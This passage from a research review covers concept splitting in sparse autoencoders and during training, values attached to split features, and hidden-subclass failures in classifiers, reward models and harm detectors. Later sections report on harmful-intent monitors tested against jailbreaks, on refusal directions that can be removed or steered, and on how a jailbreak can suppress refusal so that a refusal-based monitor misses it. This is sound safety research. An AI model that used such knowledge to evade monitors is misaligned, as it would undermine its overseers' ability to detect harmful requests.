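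The singular-value account seems to apply partly to real language models, even though they are not linear. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), models trained to predict the next word also learn concepts with larger singular values faster. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) gave every input in a synthetic task a unique label. Early in training, the inputs still clustered by the hidden attributes they shared. The paper's title describes this pattern as transient.

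The clearest case of a split comes from an invented language. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences with words from four categories, always in the order M, N, P, Q. N, P and Q each had two halves, and words from one half never appeared with words from the other. The halves of P and Q were divided again in the same way.

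The team plotted the vectors the network had learned for the P and Q words at 150 points in training. By step 24,000 the words formed two clusters, one for each category, with no structure inside them. The halves of each category had separated by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. Here one concept splits into finer ones as the network's own weights change, with no sparse dictionary involved. However, the language was designed to be hierarchical, and natural language is less orderly.

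Evidence from a model trained on ordinary text is harder to interpret. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) tracked GPT-2 small's predictions after verbs of different classes during training. For verbs of giving ("sell", "grant") and verbs of motion ("go", "flee"), the predictions began to differ by class about 50 training steps before they differed among verbs within each class. For two other classes, both differences began to appear at the same time.

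Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that this order doesn't prove that the model learned the classes first. They simulated learners that memorise each verb's continuations separately and have no representation of a class. One such learner, whose estimates improved smoothly, showed the class-first order in 85% of 5,400 runs. This happens because the two measures differ in sensitivity. The test for classes only checks whether verbs differ more between classes than within them, so it can pick up tiny differences. The test for individual verbs requires differences above a fixed size.

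Predictions can also mislead because they pass through a final table of weights that turns the network's internal state into scores for words. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies how this table, which it calls the readout, develops. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early snapshot of Pythia-1B scored "is" above "are". When the team applied the readout from the end of training to the same internal state, "are" scored higher. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, when broad word categories such as nouns for animals became detectable in its weights. A late change in behaviour may therefore mean that the readout has started to use a distinction the network already had.

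### Following features through training

Several teams have avoided this problem by tracking internal features directly. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder, an SAE that reads activations from many snapshots of a network at once. Each latent has a separate vector for every snapshot, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present in that snapshot. This keeps the dictionary constant while the network changes.

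In 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, most new features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most then persisted. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 in a sample of 100). The crosscoder for the smaller model had one feature for plural nouns and another for plural subjects, which look like a parent and child. Both were in the earliest group the team identified for that task, so there is no sign that one split to produce the other. The crosscoder also split a few very active features itself, so even this method can introduce splits that don't come from the network.

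*Crosscoding Through Time* shows a change from particular to general in Pythia-1B, the reverse of the order in Saxe and colleagues' networks. After one billion tokens of training, features for the word endings "-ans" and "-ists" mattered for subject–verb agreement. After four billion, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people had become important. Both orders can occur in one network, since a feature for a word ending can be an early, crude stand-in for a grammatical concept.

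In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on seven snapshots of two Pythia models and matched latents that fired on similar inputs. They found about 50 broad features in each model that appeared early and lasted. By the end of training, overlapping firing patterns linked 64% of active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger to these broad features, either directly or through other features.

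Of the links among the early features, 99.6% joined features that occur in similar contexts without one being a kind of the other. For example, one broad feature responded to sentence openings such as "However" and "If", but most of the narrower features under it had nothing to do with such openings. The matching is also uncertain. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 latents shared about 30% of their features when they differed only in their random starting weights. The problem was worse for designs that keep a fixed number of latents active, the type Stecher and colleagues used. Some apparent births and deaths of features may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the network.

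### What carries over from dictionaries to networks

Coarse features appear before fine ones both as a dictionary grows and as a network trains, but for different reasons. A small dictionary has no room for fine latents, while a network may have room for fine features from the start but learn the strongest correlations first. Many features in Pythia also have no broader feature of the same kind that they could have split from, much like the novel latents in Leask and colleagues' dictionaries.

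A network probably doesn't lose the parent concept when it learns finer ones, as a splitting dictionary can. A deep linear network represents a canary by combining its positions on the animal–plant and canary–salmon contrasts. Learning the canary–salmon contrast leaves the animal–plant contrast in place, so "animal" survives the split. A Matryoshka SAE also keeps its coarse latents, so it models this kind of change more closely than an ordinary SAE does.

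A growing dictionary also misses how features move during training, because it finds parent and child features in the same fixed activations. In Ge and colleagues' study, most features' directions after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions before it, and they kept rotating, but more slowly. A readout fitted to a feature's old direction would hardly respond to the new one unless training adjusted the readout too, and He and colleagues' results show that a readout can lag behind the representations it reads.

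## What becomes of a value attached to a feature that splits?

When engineers replace a dictionary with a larger one, anything they built on the old latents may stop working. Suppose an engineer scores situations by adding up the latents that fire:

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here fᵢ is how strongly latent i fires and wᵢ is the weight the engineer has given it. Sarah Constantin sketched a similar picture of value in 2015, in which an agent assigns a value to each concept in its ontology. The agent judges a situation by multiplying each value by how active the concept is and adding up the results (an inner product). A safety monitor that adds up warning signs has the same form.

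Let "dog" have weight 10 and every other latent weight 0, and suppose that latents fire with strength 1. Every picture of a dog then scores 10. The engineer now switches to a larger dictionary that has a latent for labradors. The new scores depend on what has happened to "dog" and on the weights of the new latents:

| After the dictionary grows | Labrador | Other dog |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" has vanished and its children have no weight | 0 | 0 |
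| "Dog" no longer fires on labradors, and "labrador" has no weight | 0 | 10 |
| "Dog" and "labrador" both fire on labradors, each with weight 10 | 20 | 10 |
| "Dog" has vanished, and exactly one child fires on each dog, with weight 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first failure is easy to notice because no dog scores anything. The second, absorption, could go unnoticed for a long time because most dogs still score 10. In the third, a labrador counts twice, so an agent that maximised V would prefer labradors to poodles even though nobody had decided it should.

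Copying the parent's weight to exclusive children leaves the scores unchanged only if each child fires as strongly as its parent did, which is not guaranteed. If the "labrador" latent fired five times as strongly, as the "short" latent did in the study by Chanin and colleagues, a copied weight of 10 would give labradors a score of 50. Whether copying a weight is safe therefore depends on which latents fire together and how strongly.

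### Attaching the value to a direction

The engineer can avoid choosing new weights by attaching the value to a direction in the network's activations, as a linear probe does. Let v be a list of weights on the activations. If dᵢ is the direction of latent i and b_dec is the decoder's constant, the score of the SAE's reconstruction x̂ is

v·x̂ = v·b_dec + f₁(v·d₁) + f₂(v·d₂) + …

so each latent has an implied weight, v·dᵢ. Suppose the network represents "dog" by a direction u and whatever is special about labradors by a perpendicular direction r, both of length 1. Let v = 10u and ignore the constant. Under complete absorption the "labrador" latent has direction u + r. Its implied weight is 10, and a labrador scores 10 although "dog" is silent. If both latents fire, the "labrador" latent has direction r and an implied weight of 0, and the total is again 10.

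Bussmann and colleagues describe the same effect with punctuation. When a "punctuation mark" latent splits, its direction remains as a component of the latents for commas, periods and question marks. The general concept no longer has its own latent, but a readout along its direction still works.

The implied weights reproduce the old scores in every row of the table if the reconstruction is accurate and the network's own features do not change. They also reproduce the old valuation whether or not it suits the new cases, so this method would not reveal a good reason to value labradors differently if there were one.

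### Copying a unit and halving its weight

Engineers who enlarge a trained network face a similar problem. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) describes a way to start a large network from a smaller trained one instead of from random weights. To widen a layer, they replace a hidden unit with copies that keep its incoming weights, and divide its outgoing weights by the number of copies. If a "dog" unit passes on its activity with weight 10, two copies each pass it on with weight 5. Both fire on every dog, so the total is still 10 and the larger network computes the same function as the smaller one.

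Two identical copies could keep receiving identical updates and never learn different things. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copies, unless the training method already treats units differently at random. Further training can then make the copies diverge.

The halved weights are correct only while the copies fire together. If one copy comes to fire only on labradors and the other only on other dogs, and the outgoing weights stay at 5, every dog scores 5, half its old value. Each copy would then need the full weight of 10, but setting both weights to 10 at the moment of copying would have doubled the score, because both copies still fired on every dog.

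This did no lasting harm in the experiments, because training continued on labelled images and adjusted all the weights. The team started with an image classifier that had about 30% of the usual number of parameters in most layers, and widened it to the standard size. The widened classifier learned faster than one widened with random units, and it reached the same final accuracy as one trained from scratch.

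### Regions that inherit a value

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, is an even closer parallel. In tile coding, the agent divides the possible states into regions called tiles. Each tile is a feature, and the agent estimates a state's value by adding up the weights of the tiles that contain it.

*Adaptive Tile Coding for Value Function Approximation* describes an agent that starts with four large tiles and cuts one in half whenever learning stalls. For every possible cut, the agent keeps provisional weights for the two halves. One version cuts where these weights differ most, and another cuts where finer estimates would change the agent's choice of action. The second version learned better policies than the first on both of the standard tasks tested, driving an underpowered car up a mountain and steering a robot around puddles.

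The puddle task shows why. The value of a position changes steeply inside a puddle, but the best action is much the same throughout, so finer tiles there do little to improve the agent's choices.

The researchers also reset the weights of the finished tiles to zero and restarted learning. These agents learned much more slowly than agents that had started with coarse tiles and refined them. The researchers attribute this to broad generalisation helping early in learning and narrower generalisation helping later.

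In *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu, 2019), an agent groups similar combinations of state and action into regions and splits a region after trying it often enough. Each child region "inherits all values from its parent", and the agent then updates the children separately.

The children also inherit the number of times the agent has tried the parent, which determines how much a new observation counts. The agent moves its estimate a fraction (H + 1)/(H + t) of the way towards the latest observation, where H is the number of steps in an episode and t is the number of tries, including the current one. If H = 1 and a parent splits after 16 tries, the first observation in a child region moves its estimate only one ninth of the way. In a region with no history, it would replace the estimate entirely. The agent therefore starts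 with as much confidence in the child's value as it had in the parent's, as if evidence about the whole parent region were equally good evidence about each child.

Cao and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Provably adaptive reinforcement learning in metric spaces*, tried to prove a stronger guarantee for the same algorithm and found that this inheritance broke their published proof. Each observation was counted again in the regions that inherited it, so a sum that had to stay bounded for the proof to hold no longer converged. In the corrected version, children inherit no data. The algorithm keeps using the parent to choose actions while it builds the children's estimates from a small share of new experience, and it switches to a child once that child's estimate is reliable enough. This delay makes the guarantee weaker than the one they first published. The error was in a proof, so it is not evidence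 that inheriting regions perform badly in practice.

*Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that copies some quantities and divides others when a region splits. Each child region inherits the parent's estimates and counts, but the agent divides the probability of arriving in the parent evenly among the children. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of reaching a region worth 10, which contributes 4 to its expected value. After the region splits in two, the agent has a 20% chance of reaching each half, and each half is still worth 10, so together they still contribute 4. Halving the value as well would reduce their combined contribution to 2.

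Net2Net and the inheriting regions both keep the total unchanged at the moment of the split. A crude starting value is good enough for them because later labels or rewards correct it. Without feedback that distinguishes labradors from other dogs, the starting value could persist indefinitely, or training aimed at something else could shift it. Neither method establishes whether a child ought to start with its parent's value.

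### Detectors built on latents

In practice, a detector that uses latents is a weighted sum of them, and researchers have compared such detectors with linear probes fitted directly to the activations. In their first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found the latent whose direction was closest to the probe for each of the 26 letters and used it alone as a detector. They used Google DeepMind's published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and none of the SAEs matched the probes.

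The kind of error depended on how many latents fired on each word. Detectors in the sparser SAEs raised few false alarms but missed many words, as expected if specific latents had taken over some of the cases. Detectors in the denser SAEs caught more words but raised more false alarms. The best results came with roughly 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half.

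Using several latents can repair an ordinary split. Chanin and colleagues count a letter's latent as split if adding one more latent to the detector raises the detector's F1 score by more than 0.03, a threshold that *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses. Adding the latent for small l to the one for capital L easily passes this test. But finding the right set requires labelled examples, and someone who has those can fit a linear probe without using the dictionary.

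Harmful intent matters more in practice than first letters, because a safety monitor needs to detect it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detectors for harmful intent in 2025, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. To make the task harder, they combined some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply. They also built harmless prompts from alarming texts, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. A separate test set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used different jailbreaks and disguises.

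They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and on new prompts of the same kind, and about 0.999 on the prompts from different sources. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Detectors with about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on similar prompts, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on prompts from different sources. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector using a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

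Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAE also lost some of the relevant information altogether. A probe fitted to its reconstruction, which uses every latent, scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than a probe fitted to the original activations, and 0.039 lower after the further training. On familiar prompts both losses were below 0.003, so ordinary testing would hardly have revealed them.

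Splitting and absorption may explain part of the gap, but the experiment does not isolate their effects. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may also lack some of the directions that matter, or that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. Sam Marks, commenting on their post, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have won. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts from a reasonable ontology, a question that is not specific to SAEs. Another commenter imagined that the model might have a concept that correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as people define it but is not the same concept. A latent could then describe the model's concept correctly and still be the wrong place to attach a human value.

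Latents did help the team inspect their data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this difference before training the final detectors, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

Other results from 2025 support this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that SAE-based detectors sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes were better at detecting deceptive behaviour. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained why the DeepMind team was moving from trying to understand models completely to using methods it could test on concrete tasks.

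These results do not apply equally to every dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs, which keep general latents alongside specific ones, did better than standard SAEs when a detector could use only a few latents. They also often performed as well when the dictionary grew, while other designs got worse. Shi and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that recovered features are useful for detection in particular settings.

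### One refusal direction or several

Refusal is a value that developers deliberately train into chat models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in the activations controlled whether a model refused harmful requests. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found more structure, identifying regions of directions, with up to five dimensions, that control refusal.

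Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* whether different reasons for refusing have different directions. They collected 11 sets of prompts. Some asked for help with crimes or for hateful content, while others were too vague to answer, asked for something the model could not do or treated it as human. They calculated each set's direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on prompts that called for a refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety-related directions were closer to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

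Yet adding any of the 11 directions to the activations had nearly the same effect. At the reported strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones with every direction. The wording of the refusals varied, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing expressions of confusion or reminders that the model is not human.

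An SAE helped explain how different directions could have the same effect. A few latents were active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger number were specific to particular kinds. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, and that all these parts are perpendicular. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and adding either one strengthens the shared part. In this picture, the parent remains as a component of its children, and the tendency to refuse depends mainly on that component.

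The common part does not account for all refusals. When the team removed the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety sets. The three models had about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be organised differently. The models also did not change during the study. The researchers divided their own concept of refusal more finely and found that the division corresponded to something in the activations.

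Recognising that a request is harmful is also distinct from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises an experiment that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A monitor attached to the refusal direction could therefore miss successful jailbreaks, even if it had worked well on ordinary requests, where harmfulness and refusal go together. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem in their labels by counting harmful requests as harmful whether or not the model refused them.

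## How do trained classifiers treat subclasses that their labels never named?

A classifier learns to sort cases into labeled classes, but a class often contains distinct groups that the labels don't distinguish. Researchers can label these hidden subclasses afterwards and count the classifier's mistakes in each one. Classifiers therefore provide the best-measured examples of a coarse concept that covers several finer ones.

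In these experiments the class label stands in for a value, though it is only a proxy for what people care about. The experiments are simpler than an ontological crisis because the right label for each subclass is usually clear. A labrador is a dog even if nobody mentioned labradors during training, so a classifier that doesn't label it a dog is wrong. The experiments measure how reliably training extends a settled judgment to every subclass. They don't apply to subclasses whose proper treatment is disputed.

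### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues use "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of the data that affect how well a model works. Their main example is a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray.

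A radiologist reviewing the classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set as drained or not, and 80% had a drain. The classifier's AUROC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the classifier reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without.

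This is likely because a drain is a conspicuous sign of a collapsed lung, so a network can score well partly by detecting drains. But patients with drains have already been diagnosed. The classifier did worst on untreated patients, who needed it most because a collapsed lung can kill if it isn't treated and is usually harmless once it is.

The label also doesn't fully capture the value behind it. It covers both treated and untreated lungs, so even a perfect classifier would not show which patient was in danger. An overall score makes this worse because it weights the two groups by how common they are, not by how serious an error in each would be.

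Rarity is one cause of such gaps. A hip-fracture classifier caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of one rare type and 90.0% of subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the total. But a rare subclass can be easy to detect. In a set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", only 11% of the abnormal cases showed metal hardware, yet the classifier's AUROC was 0.98 for these cases, against 0.91 overall.

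The network's AUROC was only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, the most common abnormality in that set. A radiologist who checked the labels found that only 60% of these cases had been marked abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports. The low score is therefore partly due to inconsistent labels, and not only to what the network learned from them.

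### Three ways to look for subclasses

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding hidden subclasses. One of them, schema completion, means listing the important subclasses in advance and labelling them in the test data. This lets a profession agree on what developers should report, but it misses any subclass that nobody thought to list. Labelling every subclass can take too long, and a new treatment or disease can make the list obsolete.

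In error auditing, which uncovered the problem with drains, an auditor looks by eye for patterns in the classifier's mistakes. The auditor doesn't need a list of subclasses, but a rare subclass may produce too few mistakes to form a pattern.

An algorithm can also search for subclasses by clustering cases that the network represents in similar ways, after which a person inspects the clusters with many errors. Simple clustering worked well for the collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84% of the images in a low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error one. Clustering failed on the limb X-rays, where hardware appeared in 26% of one cluster and 29% of the other. Clustering can find a subclass only if the network's representation keeps that subclass fairly separate.

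### Why a low average error can hide a failed subclass

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) explains hidden stratification with a model of how labelled data are generated. Each case has attributes Z = (Z₁, …, Zₖ), each equal to +1 or −1, and every combination of attributes is a subclass. The attributes determine the distribution of a list of numerical features V, each of which follows a bell curve. A fixed function turns the features into the data, X = g(V), and another turns the attributes into the label, Y = h(Z), which may depend on only some of them. The network is trained on X and Y but not Z.

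Each picture in the Waterbirds benchmark shows a water bird or a land bird against a background of water or land. The label depends only on the bird. In the training images, 95% of water birds are on water and 95% of land birds are on land.

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all cases. If subclass c makes up a share p_c of the data and has average error R_c, the quantity to minimise is

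R = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …

A rule based only on the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds images and wrong on every bird in an unusual place. Suppose a rule based on the bird's shape were right 94% of the time in every subclass. Ordinary training would favour the background rule because its average accuracy is one percentage point higher, even though its accuracy on the worst subclass is 0% instead of 94%. The rarer a subclass is, the less its errors reduce average accuracy.

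Sohoni and colleagues prove that, for simple linear classifiers and a certain family of distributions, ordinary training gives an accuracy on the worst subclass that shrinks to 0 in proportion to α, the rare subclasses' share of the data. Worst-group training, which minimises the largest of R₁, R₂ and so on instead of their weighted average, gives an accuracy on the worst subclass that approaches 1.

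The proof shows that ordinary training can fail this badly, but not that it usually does. Worst-group training can't close every gap, because some subclasses look so much like another class that any classifier would confuse them. Sohoni and colleagues call this inherent hardness.

### Training for the worst cluster

Worst-group training requires a subclass label for each case, and hidden subclasses have no labels. Sohoni and colleagues get around this with a method called George. They reason that a network's output depends only on its features, so the network would be equally accurate on two subclasses whose features had the same distribution. If its accuracy differs between them, the features must already separate them to some extent.

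George first trains a network on the class labels in the ordinary way. It then takes the activations of the last layer before the output, compresses them and clusters the cases within each class. Finally, it trains a new network to minimise the average error of whichever cluster has the highest. The table gives accuracies in per cent on three tasks:

| Task | Worst subclass, ordinary training | Worst subclass, George | Overall, ordinary training | Overall, George |
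|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Digits below 5 or from 5 up, with few 8s | 93.9 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Blond or not blond faces | 40.3 | 53.7 | 95.7 | 94.6 |

Performance on the worst subclass improved on all three tasks, while overall accuracy fell slightly. On the faces, however, George still performed far worse on that subclass than worst-group training with the true subclass labels, which reached 89.3%. The difficult subclass was blond men, who made up 6% of the blond faces. The cluster that best matched this subclass contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of the cluster.

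When the team clustered features from a different network, pretrained on a very large set of images, blond men made up 93% of the matching cluster. Accuracy on the subclass where the classifier did worst then rose to 87.3%. The same features worked worse than George's usual ones on the other tasks, so no single representation separated every subclass that mattered.

George did not improve results on a fourth task, telling malignant from benign skin lesions, but its clusters were still informative. About half the benign images contained a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. Among the images without a patch, most runs also separated a group in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, even though the network was trained without biopsy information. The AUROC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 for the biopsy subclass, so a clinic that set its alarm threshold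 using the overall figure would miss more cancers than intended in the difficult cases.

Clusters can also understate a problem that they help reveal. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, accuracy was 97.3% overall, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst true subclass.

### When a rare subclass becomes common

A neglected subclass does more damage if it becomes common after training. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, define subpopulation shift as a change in the proportions of groups that themselves stay the same. If Pₖ is the distribution of cases in group k, then

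P_train = π₁P₁ + π₂P₂ + … and P_test = π′₁P₁ + π′₂P₂ + …

where the shares π and π′ each add up to 1 and differ from each other.

Suppose a subclass makes up 10% of the training data, and a classifier labels half of the subclass correctly and every other case correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. If the subclass later makes up 60% of cases, accuracy falls to 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%. Only the mix of cases has changed; the classifier and the correct labels are the same. A shift like this would occur if a hospital moved the collapsed-lung classifier to a department that takes X-rays before treatment.

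Large pretrained models have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues tested tabular foundation models, which predict a missing entry in a table by comparing its row with labelled example rows. On five standard datasets, including ones about income, credit default and online shopping, TabPFN-3 had an average accuracy of 73.8% across groups but only 47.9% on the worst group. Several competing models from 2026 had similar gaps.

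In a simulation, two majority groups each supplied 45% of the example rows and two minority groups each supplied 5%. When TabPFN-3 predicted the label of a typical majority row, 97% of its attention (the weight it gives to each example) went to rows from the same group. For a typical minority row, the figure was 23%, so the prediction depended mostly on the labels of rows from other groups.

The team clustered the training rows much as George does and trained the model to do better on the worst cluster. But they adjusted only the 8,320 numbers that control attention, or 0.016% of the model. In the simulation, a typical minority row's attention to its own group rose to 56%. On the five real datasets, accuracy on the worst group rose to 72.6%, against 62.9% for George. Adjusting the same numbers to reduce average error left worst-group accuracy at 47.3%, so the gain came from the training objective.

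The model's representations stayed fixed throughout, so they already contained the information needed to classify the minority groups better, but the model was using it badly. However, estimated groups can also be misleading. On Massachusetts income data, the same method lowered accuracy on the true worst group from 77.0% to 70.9%.

### Breeds the classifier never saw

Training may also leave out a subclass entirely. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, built tests for this from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They grouped its classes into broader ones and split the members of each at random between training and testing. In one test, the training images for "dog" showed bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the test images showed Great Pyrenees and papillons. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a standard image network, ResNet-50, on two of the four tests:

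| Test | Familiar subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Unseen, after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 classes of living things | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| 26 classes of objects | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |

Random guessing would score about 6% and 4%, so the network extended its concepts to unseen subclasses, but unreliably. Retraining only the last layer on images of the new subclasses recovered most of the lost accuracy. The earlier layers had therefore learned features that could identify the new breeds as dogs, but the last layer had been fitted to the old breeds. Training on distorted images, a common way to make networks more robust, raised accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

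People handled unseen subclasses better than the networks did. Santurkar and colleagues showed paid online workers example images from two classes, without naming the classes, and asked them to sort new images between the two. The workers' accuracy fell only slightly when the new images showed subclasses missing from the examples. On the same two-way task, the best network was more accurate than the workers on familiar subclasses but less accurate on unseen ones.

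The result also depends on how coherent the parent concept is. ImageNet's original hierarchy had categories such as "covering", which includes both umbrellas and roofs. The team removed such categories because their members look too different, and the workers did better with the revised classes. Anyone would find it hard to extend a judgment about "covering" by appearance, because its members are united by their function.

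### Finding subgroups automatically

Researchers now often use "slice finding" or "slice discovery" to mean the search for groups on which a model performs poorly. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods relied on recorded information about each case, and later ones, including George, looked for clusters in learned representations.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, compared two ways of grouping 223,228 chest X-rays to evaluate a classifier for enlarged hearts. Across groups based on recorded information, such as age, sex or the angle of the X-ray, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. It varied more, from 0.61 to 0.92, across 15 groups that an algorithm made by clustering the images. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the classifier detected, ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across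 the recorded groups and from 0.10 to 0.98 across the clusters.

Part of this contrast probably comes from the method, because the algorithm clusters images partly by the classifier's own predictions. In the least accurate group, the classifier called nearly every image positive, so it correctly labeled 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. Clustering this way will tend to produce groups like that even if the images in a group have no medical feature in common.

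A test in which the subclasses were known in advance gives better evidence. The team added a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines, or both to some of the X-rays, and made these marks more common in images of enlarged hearts. Without being told about either mark, the algorithm separated the images into those with the tag, the lines, both or neither, though both marks were easy to see.

Some of the discovered groups also pointed to a recognisable cause. One group with low accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers. When the team used worst-group training with membership of that group as the only extra label, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) for patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The gain is modest, and only 200 test images were annotated for pacemakers.

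Other groups remained unexplained. Two had similar recorded characteristics, but their sensitivities differed by 24 percentage points. The groups also depended on which network supplied the representation. With a general image model, none of the 15 groups was linked to lung disease, but with a biomedical model, four were. The algorithm doesn't need a person to list the subclasses, but it can only find those that its representation distinguishes.

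*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), an earlier study by the same group (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues), found a cluster of 738 skin lesions of which a cancer classifier got only 5% right. Grouping the lesions by annotated features such as area and colour did not reveal a failure this large.

Clusters with no clear meaning are hard to act on, so Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, start from categories that doctors understand, such as age or image quality. They train models to predict these categories from the image and check the predictions on a small set of images whose categories are known. They then pass the predicted groups to existing methods for robust training. Results were mixed, with worst-group accuracy rising from 39.1% to 49.4% on skin lesions with one method but falling from 77.7% to 74.5% on chest X-rays with another.

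*CB-SLICE* (2026) instead uses networks that first predict named concepts and then derive the label from them, so that systematic errors can be traced to particular concepts. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes asking annotators which slice an example belongs to. It treats slice discovery as closely related to interpretability work with SAEs, since both try to recover unlabelled features.

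### Reward models and harm classifiers

Reward models are closer to values than image classifiers are, because developers use their scores to shape what a language model does. A dialect can be a hidden subclass for these models, since preference data rarely record it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They used rules to rewrite the texts from mainstream American English into African American Language, a dialect. A model was correct if it scored the preferred response higher.

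All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten texts. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a reward model scored a refusal higher than a response that gave a PIN when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking when the same request was in dialect.

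The rewriting may account for some of the drop. Earlier reviewers had rated text made with some of the same rules as only moderately natural. All 17 models scored mainstream responses above their rewritten versions, but when Mire and colleagues compared pairs of texts written by people, only six models favoured the mainstream one. The researchers had no human-written version of the accuracy test.

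*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports that eight leading reward models gave significantly different average scores to text associated with different demographic groups. For one model, the averages differed in 24 of the 28 pairs of groups. This is weaker evidence of error, because average scores can also differ if the texts differ in quality.

Harm classifiers can have the same problem. A 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, cited by Mire and colleagues, found racial bias both in automatic toxicity detection and in the labels people gave. Tweets in African American Language were more likely to be marked offensive. Worst-group training would not fix this, because it would only make a classifier match the biased labels more closely. Smith and colleagues tested a harmful-intent probe that was almost perfect overall, but a probe with such a high average could still fail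 on a rare kind of request.

A change of dialect is no reason to reveal an iPhone PIN, so the right answer in that case is clear. The reward models also tended to favour mainstream English responses when the prompt was in African American Language. Whether a model should reply in the user's dialect is a different kind of question, which Mire and colleagues leave for future work with speakers of the dialect.

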